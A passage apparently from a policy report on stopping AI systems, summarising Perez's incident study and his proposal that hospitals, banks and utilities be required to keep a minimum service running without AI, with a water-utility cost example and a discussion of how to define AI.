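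Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while economic and social cases mostly lacked the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents from public reports, so the figures are approximate. The findings suggest that giving officials the power to order a stop would do little about physical machinery unless someone also has a duty to make stopping possible.

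### Should essential services have to run without AI?

No law or policy that Perez examined requires an essential service to be able to operate without AI. American continuity rules for hospitals, banks and electricity companies cover emergencies and recovery but don't require this. He proposes such a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities, which would have to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Rules for each sector would set that minimum.

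The case for the duty is that an organisation that saves money by depending on an AI doesn't bear most of the harm when the AI stops. Suppose a water utility with a million customers would have to spend €2 million a year on operators, drills and backup equipment to keep a minimum service running without its AI. Without that spending, losing the AI would cut off the water for three days and cost each customer €20 a day, or €60 million in all. If the minimum service prevented 80% of that, it would save €48 million per failure, so the spending would be worthwhile for society if the AI failed more than once every 24 years on average. But if each failure cost the utility itself only €1 million in water charges, the utility would lose money on the spending even if the AI failed every year.

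Customers can't easily correct this, because they can't see whether their utility could manage without its AI, and most can't switch to another utility. The duty would also make other safety powers usable, because a regulator will hesitate to order an AI stopped if that would leave a city without water, however dangerous the AI seems.

The duty has drawbacks, though, beyond those of practice described earlier. Small utilities would find a permanent reserve expensive, although several could share one if they used different AIs. A duty set too high could also keep a hospital from adopting an AI that would save more lives than would be lost in the occasional interruption. Perez partly avoids this by asking for a minimum level of service rather than normal service. There would be little reason to apply the duty to a factory that can shut down safely.

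Organisations might also produce documents instead of the ability to cope, so the rule should specify a result and a test. It might adapt the 72-hour test described earlier. A water utility would lose all its AI systems at once, on a date the regulator picks, and have to keep safe water flowing.

Such a rule would need a careful definition of AI. Nolte and colleagues criticise the AI Act's definition as so broad that it could cover any sufficiently complex system that follows fixed rules. Read that way, a duty to run without AI might force the utility to switch off the conventional automation that is its best fallback. The technical specification ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI more narrowly, as models whose results are not completely determined by human knowledge. Under that definition, the utility could keep its simple controllers running during the test, and its staff would only have to do what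 those controllers can't.
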